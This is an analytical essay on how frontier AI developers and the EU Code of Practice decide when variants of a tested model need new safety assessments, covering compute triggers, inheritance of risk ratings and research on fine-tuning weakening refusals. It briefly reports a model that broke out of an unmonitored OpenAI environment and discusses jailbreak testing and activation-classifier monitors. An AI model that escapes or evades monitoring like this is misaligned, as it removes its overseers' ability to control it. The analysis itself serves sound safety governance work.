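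Even repeated fine-tuning adds computation slowly. If a product group added 5 percent of the parent's computation every month, again with k at 1, the total would take 20 months to double and 60 months to quadruple. Over those five years, testing every three months would mean 20 rounds of tests, and testing every six months would mean ten. For ordinary product work, the calendar is effectively the only numerical trigger for new tests.

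New parent models are different because their effective compute grows quickly. If the ninefold rise in Anthropic's example takes a year, as the company assumes in its current policy, effective compute doubles in just under four months and quadruples in about seven and a half. OpenAI's doubling rule would have triggered testing roughly three times a year. Anthropic's fourfold rule would have triggered it slightly less often than the company's six-month schedule, even for parent models.

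A fixed testing schedule sets when a company tests but not which models it tests. A company with one parent model and fifteen product versions could test the parent every six months, as scheduled, and learn nothing about the versions. The schedule helps with the versions only if the company tests each of them, or at least the one most likely to be dangerous in each area.

### Google's check for material change

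In version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, Google promised a further risk assessment if a later version of a frontier model had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Google explained that such a change might alter the model's risks or undermine the justification for accepting them. The promise covered each model until Google retired that model or deployed a more capable one. Google's recent frameworks set no compute multiple or fixed interval for assessing new versions.

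Version 3.1, from April 2026, makes part of that explanation a condition. Google now requires another full capability assessment (a "critical capability assessment") only if the new version has meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance, and Google also believes that the increase could materially undermine the justification for accepting the model's risks.

That justification depends on how capable the model is. If the model is below every capability threshold, the justification is that it lacks the abilities it would need to contribute substantially to serious harm. Fine-tuning could undermine this by lifting the model over a threshold. If the model is already above a threshold, the justification depends on safeguards and on circumstances such as how widely Google releases the model. A more capable version could undermine this without crossing another threshold, for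 instance if its answers became useful enough that occasional filter failures mattered more.

Google gathers the evidence through a screening test it calls a "material capability change assessment", typically at the end of a post-training run. It may have several checkpoints by then, and it screens various ones. It considers each model's provenance, size, modality (the kinds of input and output it handles) and scores on general capability benchmarks, and compares the result with the last checkpoint that went through a full capability assessment.

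If the new version is materially more capable, Google considers whether the justification still holds. At this stage it "may" run lightweight versions of its early warning evaluations, which test for specific dangers, to confirm that the model remains below the thresholds. In a full capability assessment, Google runs these evaluations in full and, where it considers it appropriate, adds further analysis such as outside evaluations.

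Provenance is probably the most useful of these inputs for a specialized variant. Google does not define the term, but it presumably includes the model's parent and how Google trained the model. If reviewers know that a product group trained a model on thousands of security exercises, they have a reason to look for hacking skills even before they see any scores.

General benchmarks are less informative about such a model. If Google averaged ten benchmarks, a variant that gained 30 points on the cybersecurity benchmark and none on the others would gain only 3 points on average. A careful reviewer would look at the separate scores, and a large gain in one field might count as a meaningful new capability. But if the general benchmarks include nothing on cybersecurity, Google would learn of the improvement only from the variant's provenance or an optional lightweight test.

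Google's timing also suits some variants better than others. It names only post-training runs as an occasion for the check, though it does not limit itself to them. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning end in such a run, so it is clear when to check the model. Quantizing a model or giving it new tools may not involve one.

### A narrower duty or a clearer procedure

Read literally, the new condition narrows Google's duty, because a model must now meet both the old condition and the new one before it needs a further risk assessment. For example, a model that became much better at translating Finnish would have needed one under version 3.0, because its performance had materially increased. Under version 3.1, Google can skip the assessment if it decides that translation has no bearing on the justification.

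Few people would object to skipping biological weapons tests for a translation model, but the decision is harder for a variant whose new skill might matter, such as one trained to plan laboratory work. To judge whether the variant's improvement threatens the justification, Google has to answer much the same question as it would in a full capability assessment. It can decide this before any such assessment, based on its own belief, without having to run even the lightweight danger tests.

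Google's glossary makes the wording harder to apply. It defines "material capability increases" as improvements that Google believes could materially undermine its justifications, for example by reaching a Critical Capability Level that the previous version had not reached. The main text treats the increase and its effect on the justification separately. Staff who used the glossary's definition from the start could dismiss a large improvement as immaterial because they did not think it was dangerous.

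There is also a good case that version 3.1 is an improvement, partly because the earlier promise was looser than its best-known sentence suggests. Google wrote in version 3.0 that the steps of a risk assessment "do not need to be repeated where a previous risk assessment is still appropriate". Staff could therefore already decide that a more capable version needed no new dangerous-capability tests. Version 3.1 makes that decision explicit and sets out a procedure for it.

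The procedure fills some gaps in version 3.0, which did not set a baseline for judging whether a later version was materially better. The comparison could have been with the previous release, the original parent or something in between. Version 3.1 uses the last fully assessed checkpoint. It also drops the clause that ended the promise once Google deployed a more capable model. This helps with product versions of older parents, which may still be in development when a stronger model comes out. However, Google's definition of a frontier model leaves some doubt about whether these versions remain in scope.

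Google's new Tracked Capability Levels also make the condition about justification easier to meet. These are lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm. Google has set them for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for a model's ability to understand its situation and get around basic oversight. A variant that crosses one of these levels undermines the argument that it is below every threshold, even if it has not reached a Critical Capability Level. Under version 3.0, only Critical Capability Levels counted.

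A staff member at GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, took the favorable view in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The reviewer welcomes the clearer structure, which makes it easier to see when and how Google reassesses new versions, and does not describe the added condition as a loss. But the reviewer criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment and for its thin section on governance, which leaves unclear who makes which decisions and who can block a release. That criticism matters here because so much now depends on what Google believes about a justification.

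Version 3.1 is the better procedure, but its guarantee could easily be stronger. It says only that Google "may" run the lightweight danger tests on a materially improved version, so outsiders cannot tell how often Google does. If Google committed to running them on every such version, it would still avoid months of work on the translation model, and it would have evidence for its belief about the laboratory model.

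Like Anthropic in 2023, Google has a safety margin to cover the time between full assessments. It sets "alert thresholds" somewhat below the Critical Capability Levels, to flag a model that might reach one before the next assessment. The size of the margin should depend on how much a model can improve between assessments. Google sets no maximum time between them, so the margin works only if the check for material change reliably detects large improvements. Google says it may move the alert thresholds or run danger tests more often if progress is too fast for the existing margin.

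### What became of Anthropic's numbers

Anthropic's numbers stayed in place until February 2026, when version 3.0 replaced the whole system. The company lists no change to the numbers in its summaries of versions 2.1 and 2.2.

| Version | What prompts action | Basis for comparison | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Fourfold effective compute, or three months | Earlier tests | Test for dangerous capabilities |
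| 2.0, October 2024 | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of post-training enhancements | Earlier comprehensive assessment | Carry out a comprehensive assessment |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Release of a "significantly more capable" model | Models in the latest Risk Report | Publish a discussion of how the model changes the report's analysis |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Release of a "significantly more capable" model | All models whose risks Anthropic has publicly analyzed | Publish an analysis of the model's risks |

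Anthropic has not replaced the fourfold rule. It now mentions multiples of effective compute only in the ninefold example, which explains what doubling the pace of AI progress would mean. The six-month limit now applies to the gap between Risk Reports. Anthropic defended the latest changes to these reports with reasons similar to those it gave in 2024. It wants the reports to be more thorough than system cards and to stay applicable for several months.

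The new schedule is better for variants in one respect: Risk Reports cover every public model, so Anthropic cannot meet the deadline by examining the parent alone. But the schedule sets no minimum for testing a minor variant. It requires an account of the evidence instead of the round of tests that the old rule required.

The same shift affects the rule for releases between reports. Anthropic publishes something when a model is "significantly more capable", and runs new tests only to the extent that a credible publication needs them. In practice, it would presumably test a much stronger model thoroughly. For a modest product version, the rule gives no figure that outsiders could use to judge whether a publication was due.

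Anthropic has also widened the set of models it compares a new model with. In version 3.0, the set was the models in its most recent Risk Report. By version 3.4, it was all models whose risks Anthropic had analyzed in any public document, including a system card. The change probably came with version 3.3 in May, when Anthropic reported refining its approach to these updates.

The difference matters when models appear in quick succession. Suppose the best model in the latest Risk Report scores 50 on a capability measure. Anthropic then releases a model that scores 60, with a risk analysis in its system card, and a few weeks later a coding version that scores 65. Under version 3.0, the coding model would be 15 points ahead of the relevant models. Under version 3.4, it would be 5 points ahead, so it would be less likely to count as significantly more capable. This is reasonable if the system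 card's analysis was good enough to support both models.

Anthropic's list of relevant analyses covers chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment "or" automated research. Read literally, the list allows a model into the comparison after a public analysis of just one of these areas, though Anthropic may have meant to require all three. Under the literal reading, a strong model that Anthropic had examined only for misalignment could raise the threshold for testing a later variant with much greater knowledge of biology.

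The rule for public releases also depends entirely on capability. A variant that has lost some of its parent's trained refusals but is no more capable does not trigger the rule, even if it is much riskier. Anthropic compares risks directly for models that only its staff use. It must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that such a model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those already analyzed. Comparing risks directly would suit public variants too.

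Critics of version 3.0 objected more to the loss of firm commitments than to any particular number. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions, and described flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle. For product versions, the loss is smaller than the criticism suggests, because the fourfold rule would almost never have applied to them. The change for them is that Anthropic no longer has a fixed deadline for new tests.

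### OpenAI's rule for updating reports

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, applies an idea similar to Google's to a model's safety report. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI updates this report, as appropriate, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". OpenAI completes a systemic risk assessment before updating the report.

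OpenAI's rule is broader than Google's in one useful way, since it can apply even when a model has not become more capable. Its examples include material changes in capabilities through further post-training, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and serious incidents. An unchanged model could therefore qualify if a product group connected it to a company's mail, files and payment systems. A variant whose safeguards had deteriorated could also qualify, if OpenAI learned of the deterioration.

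OpenAI also checks every six months whether to update the reports on its "most capable frontier models", which are unlikely to include a small product version. Even for one of these models, OpenAI considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last one, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if it considers the model similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice.

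The exception for an upcoming release saves work on a report that will soon be out of date. It is less convincing for variants, because existing coding or search versions can stay in use after a new flagship is released. OpenAI also does not explain what happens if the planned release is delayed by several months.

Between full assessments, OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations to check whether it needs more safeguards or a new report. It might do so, for example, when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. These evaluations would suit product versions because they need few resources and OpenAI could run them before each release. But both the tests and their timing are optional, so no change to a model automatically triggers them. In 2023, OpenAI made a firmer promise to test as often as necessary to catch non-trivial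 changes.

### A hypothetical: ten small updates

All these rules compare a new model with an older one, and the choice of older model can matter more than how large a change triggers a new test. A hypothetical developer has a parent model that scores 50 on a 100-point benchmark and has passed a full capability assessment. Its policy requires a new full assessment before release for any gain of at least 10 points. The developer then releases ten updates, each scoring 3 points higher than the one before.

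| Update | Score | Gain over the last release | Gain over the last fully assessed version | New assessment, using the last fully assessed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 3 | 3 | No |
| 2 | 56 | 3 | 6 | No |
| 3 | 59 | 3 | 9 | No |
| 4 | 62 | 3 | 12 | Yes |
| 5 | 65 | 3 | 3 | No |
| 6 | 68 | 3 | 6 | No |
| 7 | 71 | 3 | 9 | No |
| 8 | 74 | 3 | 12 | Yes |
| 9 | 77 | 3 | 3 | No |
| 10 | 80 | 3 | 6 | No |

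If the developer measures from the last release, the gain is always 3 points and no update needs an assessment. After ten updates, the model is 30 points better than the only version the developer assessed. If the developer instead measures from the last fully assessed version, it assesses updates 4 and 8, and the tenth update is only 6 points ahead of update 8.

The same result holds whenever each update adds s points and the trigger is d points, with s smaller than d. If the developer measures change from the last release, the trigger never fires, and the unassessed gain after n updates is ns, limited only by the top of the scale. If the developer measures from the last fully assessed version, the unassessed gain of a released model always stays below d.

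Version 3.1 of Google's framework measures change from the last fully assessed checkpoint, which is the safer choice. The lightweight danger tests do not reset this starting point, because they are not full capability assessments. The same approach would also work for a chain of product versions, such as a security tool that one group makes from another group's coding model, as long as Google tracks each model's origins.

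The baseline for judging how much a model has changed moves more easily at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Each new Anthropic Risk Report adds the latest small updates to the baseline, even if it analyzes them only briefly. OpenAI checks every six months for changes since it last updated a model's report, so if it decides not to update the report, the baseline stays the same.

However, Google's condition about justification would remove the firm limit in the hypothetical. Suppose the invented developer adopted it and decided that update 4's gain of 12 points did not threaten its reasons for accepting the risk. It would skip the full assessment, and the starting point would stay at 50. The gain would grow to 15 points at update 5 and 18 at update 6, and the developer would have to consider the justification again at every release. If it reached the same conclusion in all seven decisions from update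 4 to update 10, the model on sale would score 80, and its last full capability assessment would still be the parent's.

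## When a variant inherits the results of the model it came from

OpenAI's main rule on inheritance is in footnote 6 of the Preparedness Framework. It applies to models that the company distills, fine-tunes or quantizes from a parent it has found to be below High. Such models will "ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly.

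OpenAI doesn't explain whether "safety measures" include tests. If the phrase means only safeguards, the footnote adds little, because a model below High needs no special safeguards anyway. But OpenAI attached the footnote to its list of releases that the framework covers, which suggests that the footnote also exempts these variants from testing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the new framework that way. He complained that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models and was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad overall to see the update (Fortune, 2025).

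Adler was right that OpenAI narrowed its commitment. In 2023, the company promised to test as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability. Footnote 6 requires it to act only when there is reason to suspect a significant change. The framework still covers any fine-tuned model with a plausible chance of reaching a new threshold.

The footnote does not address parent models at or above High. If a parent is High in one area and below High in another, the wording could mean either that one High rating removes the exemption entirely or that OpenAI should apply the footnote area by area.

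### What OpenAI does when the parent is High

OpenAI treated GPT-5, one such parent, as High in biology and chemistry but not in cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. In November 2025, it released GPT-5.1 Instant, a more conversational model, and GPT-5.1 Thinking, a reasoning model. *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) covers the Preparedness Framework in three sentences.

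In biology and chemistry, OpenAI kept treating the new models as High and applying the corresponding safeguards, without reporting any new biology scores. In the other two areas, it evaluated near-final checkpoints and concluded that the models had no "plausible chance of reaching a High threshold". This wording nearly matches the framework's scope clause, so OpenAI was using the tests to find out whether the framework required further work in those areas.

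OpenAI therefore tested the models in the areas where footnote 6 might have excused it from testing, and relied on the parent's rating in the area that the footnote doesn't address. Inheriting a High rating is the cautious choice unless a variant might reach Critical, a possibility that the addendum doesn't discuss for biology. If OpenAI wrongly assumes that a variant is still High, the extra safeguards cause some unnecessary refusals. Wrongly assuming that it is still below High means releasing a dangerous model without the right safeguards.

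OpenAI also retested the models' ordinary refusals. Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on harassment, hateful language and disallowed sexual content, and about as well at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). Instant resisted jailbreaks better than its predecessor. None of these tests measured help with biological weapons, but they showed that refusals can weaken in one category without weakening in another.

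Later system cards have extended high ratings to more models, including cheaper ones.

| Model | Released | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant and Thinking | November 2025 | High | Below High | Below High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | July 2026 | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | High | Critical | Below High |
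| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | High | Critical | High |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives Luna, the fastest and cheapest of the three GPT-5.6 models, the same ratings as the flagship, Sol. OpenAI adapted the safeguards to each model's capabilities. Safeguards can also pass from a specialized model to a general one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) says that GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first general-purpose model with protections for High cyber capability, and that OpenAI built them on its work for the coding model GPT-5.3 Codex.

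OpenAI relies less on inheritance when it trains a model in a dangerous field. In October 2026 it released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for medicinal chemistry, genomics and other life-science research. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight biological and chemical evaluations, including virology troubleshooting and a screen for how coronaviruses enter cells. It also covers cybersecurity and self-improvement, and its safeguards include trust-based access limits. The testing is much more extensive than in the GPT-5.1 addendum.

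Footnote 6 now covers very few cases. When OpenAI wrote it in April 2025, all of its models were below High in every area. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first externally released model to reach High in self-improvement. Because that model is High or Critical in all three areas, the footnote can't apply to its variants on either reading. OpenAI has handled descendants of High models sensibly so far, but it has done so case by case in system cards, with no written rule to hold it to.

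### The European rule for "similarly safe or safer" models

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has a much more detailed rule. The European Commission published the Code in July 2025, and companies can sign it to show how they comply with the EU's AI Act. Appendix 2 of the Code's safety and security chapter defines a "similarly safe or safer" model. A company applies the definition separately to each systemic risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control, so a variant can qualify for one risk but not another.

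The company first chooses a safe reference model. This can be a model that the company has taken through the Code's full risk assessment, judged to have acceptable risks and reported on to the EU's AI Office, or one that was already on the market when the Code came out. In both cases, the company must know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards, and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The Code presumes that a company knows enough about its own models.

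The new model then has to pass three comparisons with the reference model:

- **Risk scenarios.** After working through how the new model could cause harm, the company foresees no materially different scenario.
- **Benchmarks.** The new model scores no higher on any relevant lightweight benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
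- **Known differences.** The company knows of no difference in design, capabilities, behavioral tendencies, safeguards or access to tools that could foreseeably raise the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has risen.

The company has to add a safety margin for measurement errors and for gaps in its knowledge of the reference model. If that model later loses its reference status, the company has six months to find another one or complete the work it skipped.

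For any risk where a model qualifies, the company doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators before release or give outside evaluators free access to the model afterwards. If the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company can also skip the six-monthly update of its safety report, which the Code otherwise requires for the company's most capable models. The company must still do its own assessment of the model.

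Under the Code, even a very capable model can be a "safe" reference model if the company has shown that its risks are acceptable, and safeguards can help show this. A variant of a Critical model could therefore qualify if it kept the same safeguards and was no more capable. This fills the gap that footnote 6 leaves.

Because test scores vary by chance, a variant can fail the benchmark comparison even if it is no more capable than its parent. Suppose the two are equally capable and are compared on ten independent benchmarks. The variant has an even chance of scoring higher on each one, so without any margin for error, the chance that it never does so is (1/2)^10, or about one in a thousand. Even with a margin of two standard errors on each benchmark, it would fail at least one comparison about a fifth of the time. Companies will therefore often need the allowance for minor gains, and deciding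 whether a gain is minor takes judgment.

The third draft of the Code, from March 2025, gave relief to a "safely derived model", which a developer had to make from a model it had already assessed. The final version dropped the requirement that one model be derived from the other but kept the comparison between them.

This was probably an improvement, because descent from an assessed model can be a poor guide to safety. A developer can make a variant more dangerous than its parent by training it on security exercises. A small model trained from scratch, on the other hand, may be weaker than an assessed model in every way. The final wording also makes it unnecessary to decide whether a distilled model derives from its teacher.

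But descent, which the final rule doesn't require, gives some information about how a model will behave. A quantized copy has nearly the same weights as its parent, so the two are likely to behave alike even on untested tasks. Two unrelated models with equal benchmark scores may differ widely on other tasks. The Code's question about known differences partly makes up for this, although a company will know less about the differences between unrelated models.

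In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI relies on the final rule, in Appendix 2.2, for one of the exceptions to its six-monthly check of safety reports. It sets no benchmarks or margins of its own for judging whether a model qualifies. For a fast version of a flagship, the exception would spare OpenAI a report but not testing before release, since every model within the framework's scope must still undergo a set of automated evaluations.

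### Three premises

The argument for inheritance has three premises:

1. In every tracked area, the variant is no more capable than its parent, within a margin.
2. The parent's safeguards still work in the variant.
3. The developer deploys the variant with no greater access or tools than the parent had.

If all three premises are true, the variant can do no more harm than the parent, beyond what the margin allows, so the parent's assessment covers it. The safeguards premise is usually the most important when the parent is above a threshold, but it hardly matters when the parent is below every threshold.

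The margin in the capability premise needs care. Let P be the parent's score in one area, T the score at which a model becomes dangerous, and e the largest gain that a developer is willing to ignore. A finding that the parent is below the threshold carries over to the variant only if

P + e < T.

With a threshold of 75 and a margin of 5, the finding carries over from a parent that scored 60 but not from one that scored 72. A developer should therefore allow less room for improvement when the parent was close to the threshold. Footnote 6 treats all parents below High alike, however close they came to the threshold.

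The premise that a variant's safeguards work as well as its parent's can be false even if the variant is no more capable. If the parent's safeguards stop 99 of every 100 dangerous requests and the variant's stop 97, three times as many get through. A test of coding or reasoning could easily miss that drop.

The premise about access can fail even when the weights stay the same. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI (2026) updated GPT-6 Astra's system card with an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. The company said dots build on existing model and agent capabilities. That supports the first premise, but an agent that is always running has more opportunity to act than a chatbot that responds only when prompted.

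No developer's inheritance rule requires a direct test of all three premises.

| Rule | No more capable | Safeguards still work | No greater access or tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, footnote 6 | Presumed, unless there is reason to believe otherwise | Not addressed, since the parent is below High | Not addressed, though the scope clause covers significant changes in deployment |
| EU Code, Appendix 2 | Lightweight benchmarks for each risk | No known difference that could raise the risk | No new risk scenario and no known difference that could raise the risk |
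| Google, version 3.1 | General benchmarks and provenance, with optional danger tests | Considered once capability has materially increased | The parent's tests anticipate likely products |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Judgment on whether the model is "significantly more capable" | Next Risk Report | Next Risk Report |

The EU's rule is the most complete, but it is weak on safeguards because a company has to consider only the differences it knows of or can reasonably foresee. A product group that never ran a jailbreak test on its variant might not know of any differences. OpenAI's framework could support a better check. For every safeguard it selects, the company identifies a way to measure how well the safeguard works and a minimum result. It could repeat those measurements on each variant of a High or Critical parent.

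### What inheritance saves

The best practical argument for inheritance is the pace of releases. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. By 17 November, it had published safety documents for dots, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-Rosalind-6 and the two GPT-6.2 models. If OpenAI had required a full capability assessment for each one, it would have had to delay most of these releases or run several assessments at once with a limited number of experts.

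It is a poor use of those experts' time to repeat their work on a 4-bit copy of a model they have just examined. They could instead examine the next parent model, where the uncertainty is greatest, or develop better tests. Anthropic made a similar argument in 2024 when it replaced its three-month testing cycle.

There is also a technical argument for inheriting results. A variant for everyday use will often be weaker than the specially prepared version of the parent that OpenAI tests, so the parent's result should be a reasonable upper estimate of what a smaller or lightly tuned model can do, provided the testers did their work well.

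Inheritance also lets a developer build one strong set of safeguards and use it many times. OpenAI partly followed this pattern with GPT-6.1 Terra. It documented the model in an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) but still ran separate tests of jailbreaks, prompt injection (hidden instructions in material that a model reads) and whether the model respects warnings. These tests take far less time than a biology study, and they check whether the safeguards still work on the variant, which is the premise most likely to fail when the parent is above a threshold.

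### Where inheritance can fail

If the testers missed an ability in the parent model, the mistake carries over to every variant that inherits the result. Further training might also bring out that ability in a variant, and the parent's result could then be too low to serve as an upper estimate of what the variant can do.

"Reason to believe" is also a weak trigger, because it depends on someone's estimate of an untested model. Such an estimate can go wrong, as it did in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke out, and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). That was a failure of monitoring during development and did not involve inheritance, but the people who judge whether a variant needs tests must make the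 same kind of estimate, and they may know the model less well.

GPT-6.2 is a better test of the premises, if its models descend from earlier ones as their names suggest. Eleven weeks after the release of GPT-6 Astra, its successor became the first of OpenAI's externally released models to cross the High threshold for self-improvement. A developer that had assumed the two models were equally capable would have missed this. OpenAI didn't assume that, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists evaluations in all three tracked areas, including separate sets for High and Critical biological capabilities.

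Mowshowitz also cites OpenAI's statement that it adjusted both models' refusals of high-risk requests after finding that they had become less resistant to jailbreaks. OpenAI caught the problem because it tested the new models. A minor product version with the same weakness could reach users if the developer assumed that it refused requests as reliably as its parent model.

Even safeguards outside the model may be harder to transfer than they seem. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI introduced monitoring that starts with activation classifiers, which inspect a model's internal activity at every token. Each classifier is trained to recognize dangerous activity inside one particular model. A distilled student has different weights and often a different design, so it would probably need a new classifier. Fine-tuning changes the internal activity less, but enough that the developer should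 check the old classifier before relying on it.

Such monitoring also costs money. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20 percent to the computation used to run the monitored models. That figure comes from work inside the company and may not apply to products. Still, a product group that chose a small variant because it was cheap would have a reason to prefer lighter protection.

These objections support a screening test more than a full assessment. A developer can safely let a variant inherit a High rating, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.1. Before letting a variant inherit a finding that its parent was below a threshold, the developer should at least run automated tests in any area close to what the variant learned. Inheritance mostly saves months of expert work, and a developer who runs a short automated test still keeps nearly all of that saving.

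### Two hypothetical variants

Two hypothetical products illustrate the consequences of the current rules. Both are derived from a developer's best model, which has undergone a full capability assessment. That model is above the first danger threshold in biology, with safeguards in place, and below the first threshold in cybersecurity. It scores 60 on an automated set of security tests, and the developer looks more closely at any model that scores 75 or higher.

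The first variant is a coding model. A product group gives the parent further reinforcement learning on programming tasks, using 2 percent as much computation as the parent's original training. The variant scores 12 points higher than the parent on a programming benchmark and no higher on general benchmarks. It would score 68 on the security tests, although nobody knows this yet. It runs on the developer's servers with the same filters, monitoring and tools as the parent.

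Under OpenAI's rules, the variant can inherit the parent's High rating and safeguards in biology. In cybersecurity, footnote 6 would ordinarily exempt it, but the large gain in programming is a reason to believe that its hacking skills have improved too. If OpenAI agrees that the variant has a plausible chance of reaching High, the framework covers it and requires the automated evaluations. The score of 68 on this screening test is below the level that calls for closer study, so the Safety Advisory Group may stop there.

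Google would treat the coding model as a version of its parent, because the original training run is still the main source of its base capabilities. After the reinforcement learning, Google would check it for material change from the parent. The programming gain and the kind of training should attract attention, and Google may run a lightweight cybersecurity test, which would find that the model remains below the threshold. Google could then reasonably keep its justification for accepting the risk. This path also ends in a screening test, but the check might not include any security test.

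Anthropic would ask whether the coding model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has publicly analyzed. Since the model's general abilities haven't changed, the answer could well be no. Better programming might matter for automated AI research, one of the risks Anthropic tracks, but a 12-point gain wouldn't necessarily settle the question. The next Risk Report would have to cover the model if it was still in public use, but wouldn't necessarily include new tests. The outcome on this path is **neither**.

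The second variant is a model for phones. The developer distills the parent into a student with 3 billion weights, which scores far below the parent on every general benchmark. It runs entirely on the phone, so the developer's filters and monitoring don't cover it.

OpenAI can't rely on footnote 6 for the biology rating because the parent is High in that area, so the general scope rule applies. If OpenAI judges from the student's size and low scores that the student has no plausible chance of reaching any threshold, the framework doesn't apply, and the path ends in **neither**. If OpenAI couldn't rule out High capability in biology, it would have to bring the student into scope and start with a screening test, because the parent's Safeguards Report assumes filters and monitoring that the phone doesn't have.

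At Google, the student would most likely count as a separate model that isn't on the frontier. Google may run its check for material change on such a model but doesn't have to, so the result is again **neither**.

Anthropic's path also ends in **neither**, because the student is a much weaker model and so isn't significantly more capable than the models Anthropic has already analyzed. The next Risk Report would have to cover the student on the same terms as the coding model, but Anthropic would struggle to justify analyzing it together with the parent, because the student runs without the parent's filters.

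## What fine-tuning and distillation do to capabilities and safeguards

A developer that applies a parent model's evaluation results to a variant assumes that the variant has gained no dangerous ability and that its safeguards still work. Researchers have tested both assumptions, mostly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Their findings support the first assumption if the parent has already been trained thoroughly, except for the skills that the extra training targets. Trained refusals are less dependable, because fine-tuning on harmless data, distillation and even rounding the weights can weaken them, sometimes with no loss of quality that a product team would notice.

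### An attempt to push a model over the threshold

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. OpenAI would be unable to monitor or withdraw it, so it had to consider what others might train the model to do. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a near-final version to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system and assumed an attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing. The fine-tuned versions almost never refused dangerous requests, so refusals could not hide what they could do.

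For biology, the researchers trained the model to browse the web and answer questions about laboratory work, including finding errors in experimental protocols. They compared it with o3, which OpenAI had judged below High. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and lower on the other three in-house tests. On four tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average. Human experts were better at debugging protocols.

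Much of the fine-tuned model's gain in biology came from the loss of refusals and from access to a browser, so the gain overstates how much biology the model learned. On written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline of about 20 percent.

The cybersecurity version was trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a small system to find a hidden text. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error. On simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it had hints. Most failures occurred because the model misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools or gave up on promising approaches too soon, and had little to do with security. The researchers also trained the model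 on another model's successful solutions and let it choose among several possible next steps. None of these methods added more than four points.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either area. This is good evidence for the presumption in footnote 6 of the Preparedness Framework that a variant of a parent model below High will also be below High, because few product groups would train a model so intensively in a dangerous field.

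But the result depends on the parent model. OpenAI had already given gpt-oss extensive reinforcement learning, which left less for further training to improve, and the model was some distance below the High threshold in cybersecurity. A parent model just below that threshold would need a much smaller gain to cross it. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that their training sets were small, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and that they used simple scaffolding. A later developer with better data might make the same model more capable.

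An earlier experiment by METR (2024) suggests why the parent model's training matters so much. METR tested successive versions of GPT-4 as agents on 195 tasks in programming, research and question answering. The model succeeded on 5 percent of the tasks before OpenAI's post-training, while the post-trained June 2023 version succeeded on 30 percent, an improvement comparable to that from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR then added better prompts, more tools and a second model to choose among possible actions, which raised the success rate to 38 percent, but this increase was not statistically significant.

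METR spent only a day or two prompting the raw model, so the first jump is probably overstated. Even so, a developer that assessed a parent model before post-training could badly underestimate what its variants can do. It is safer for variants to inherit the assessment of a fully trained version.

### Gains in one skill and gains across the board

The previous cases measured ability directly. A compute-equivalent gain expresses an improvement as the extra training computation that would have had the same effect. If a model trained with computation C reaches a certain score after an enhancement, and an unenhanced model would need C′ to reach that score, the gain is

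g = C′/C.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated this gain for fourteen methods from published results. Their estimates help to fill in the unknown in the formula for effective compute, 1 + kf, where f is the share of the parent's computation spent on later training and k is how productive that training is per unit. If the variant's effective compute is g, then

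k = (g − 1)/f.

| Later training | Where researchers measured the gain | f | g | Implied k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a calculator, search engine and other tools | Questions on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | over 20 | over 19,000 |
| Using a web browser | Question answering | 0.01% | over 13 | over 120,000 |
| Learning from a larger model's explanations | A range of benchmarks | 2.5% | about 10 | about 360 |
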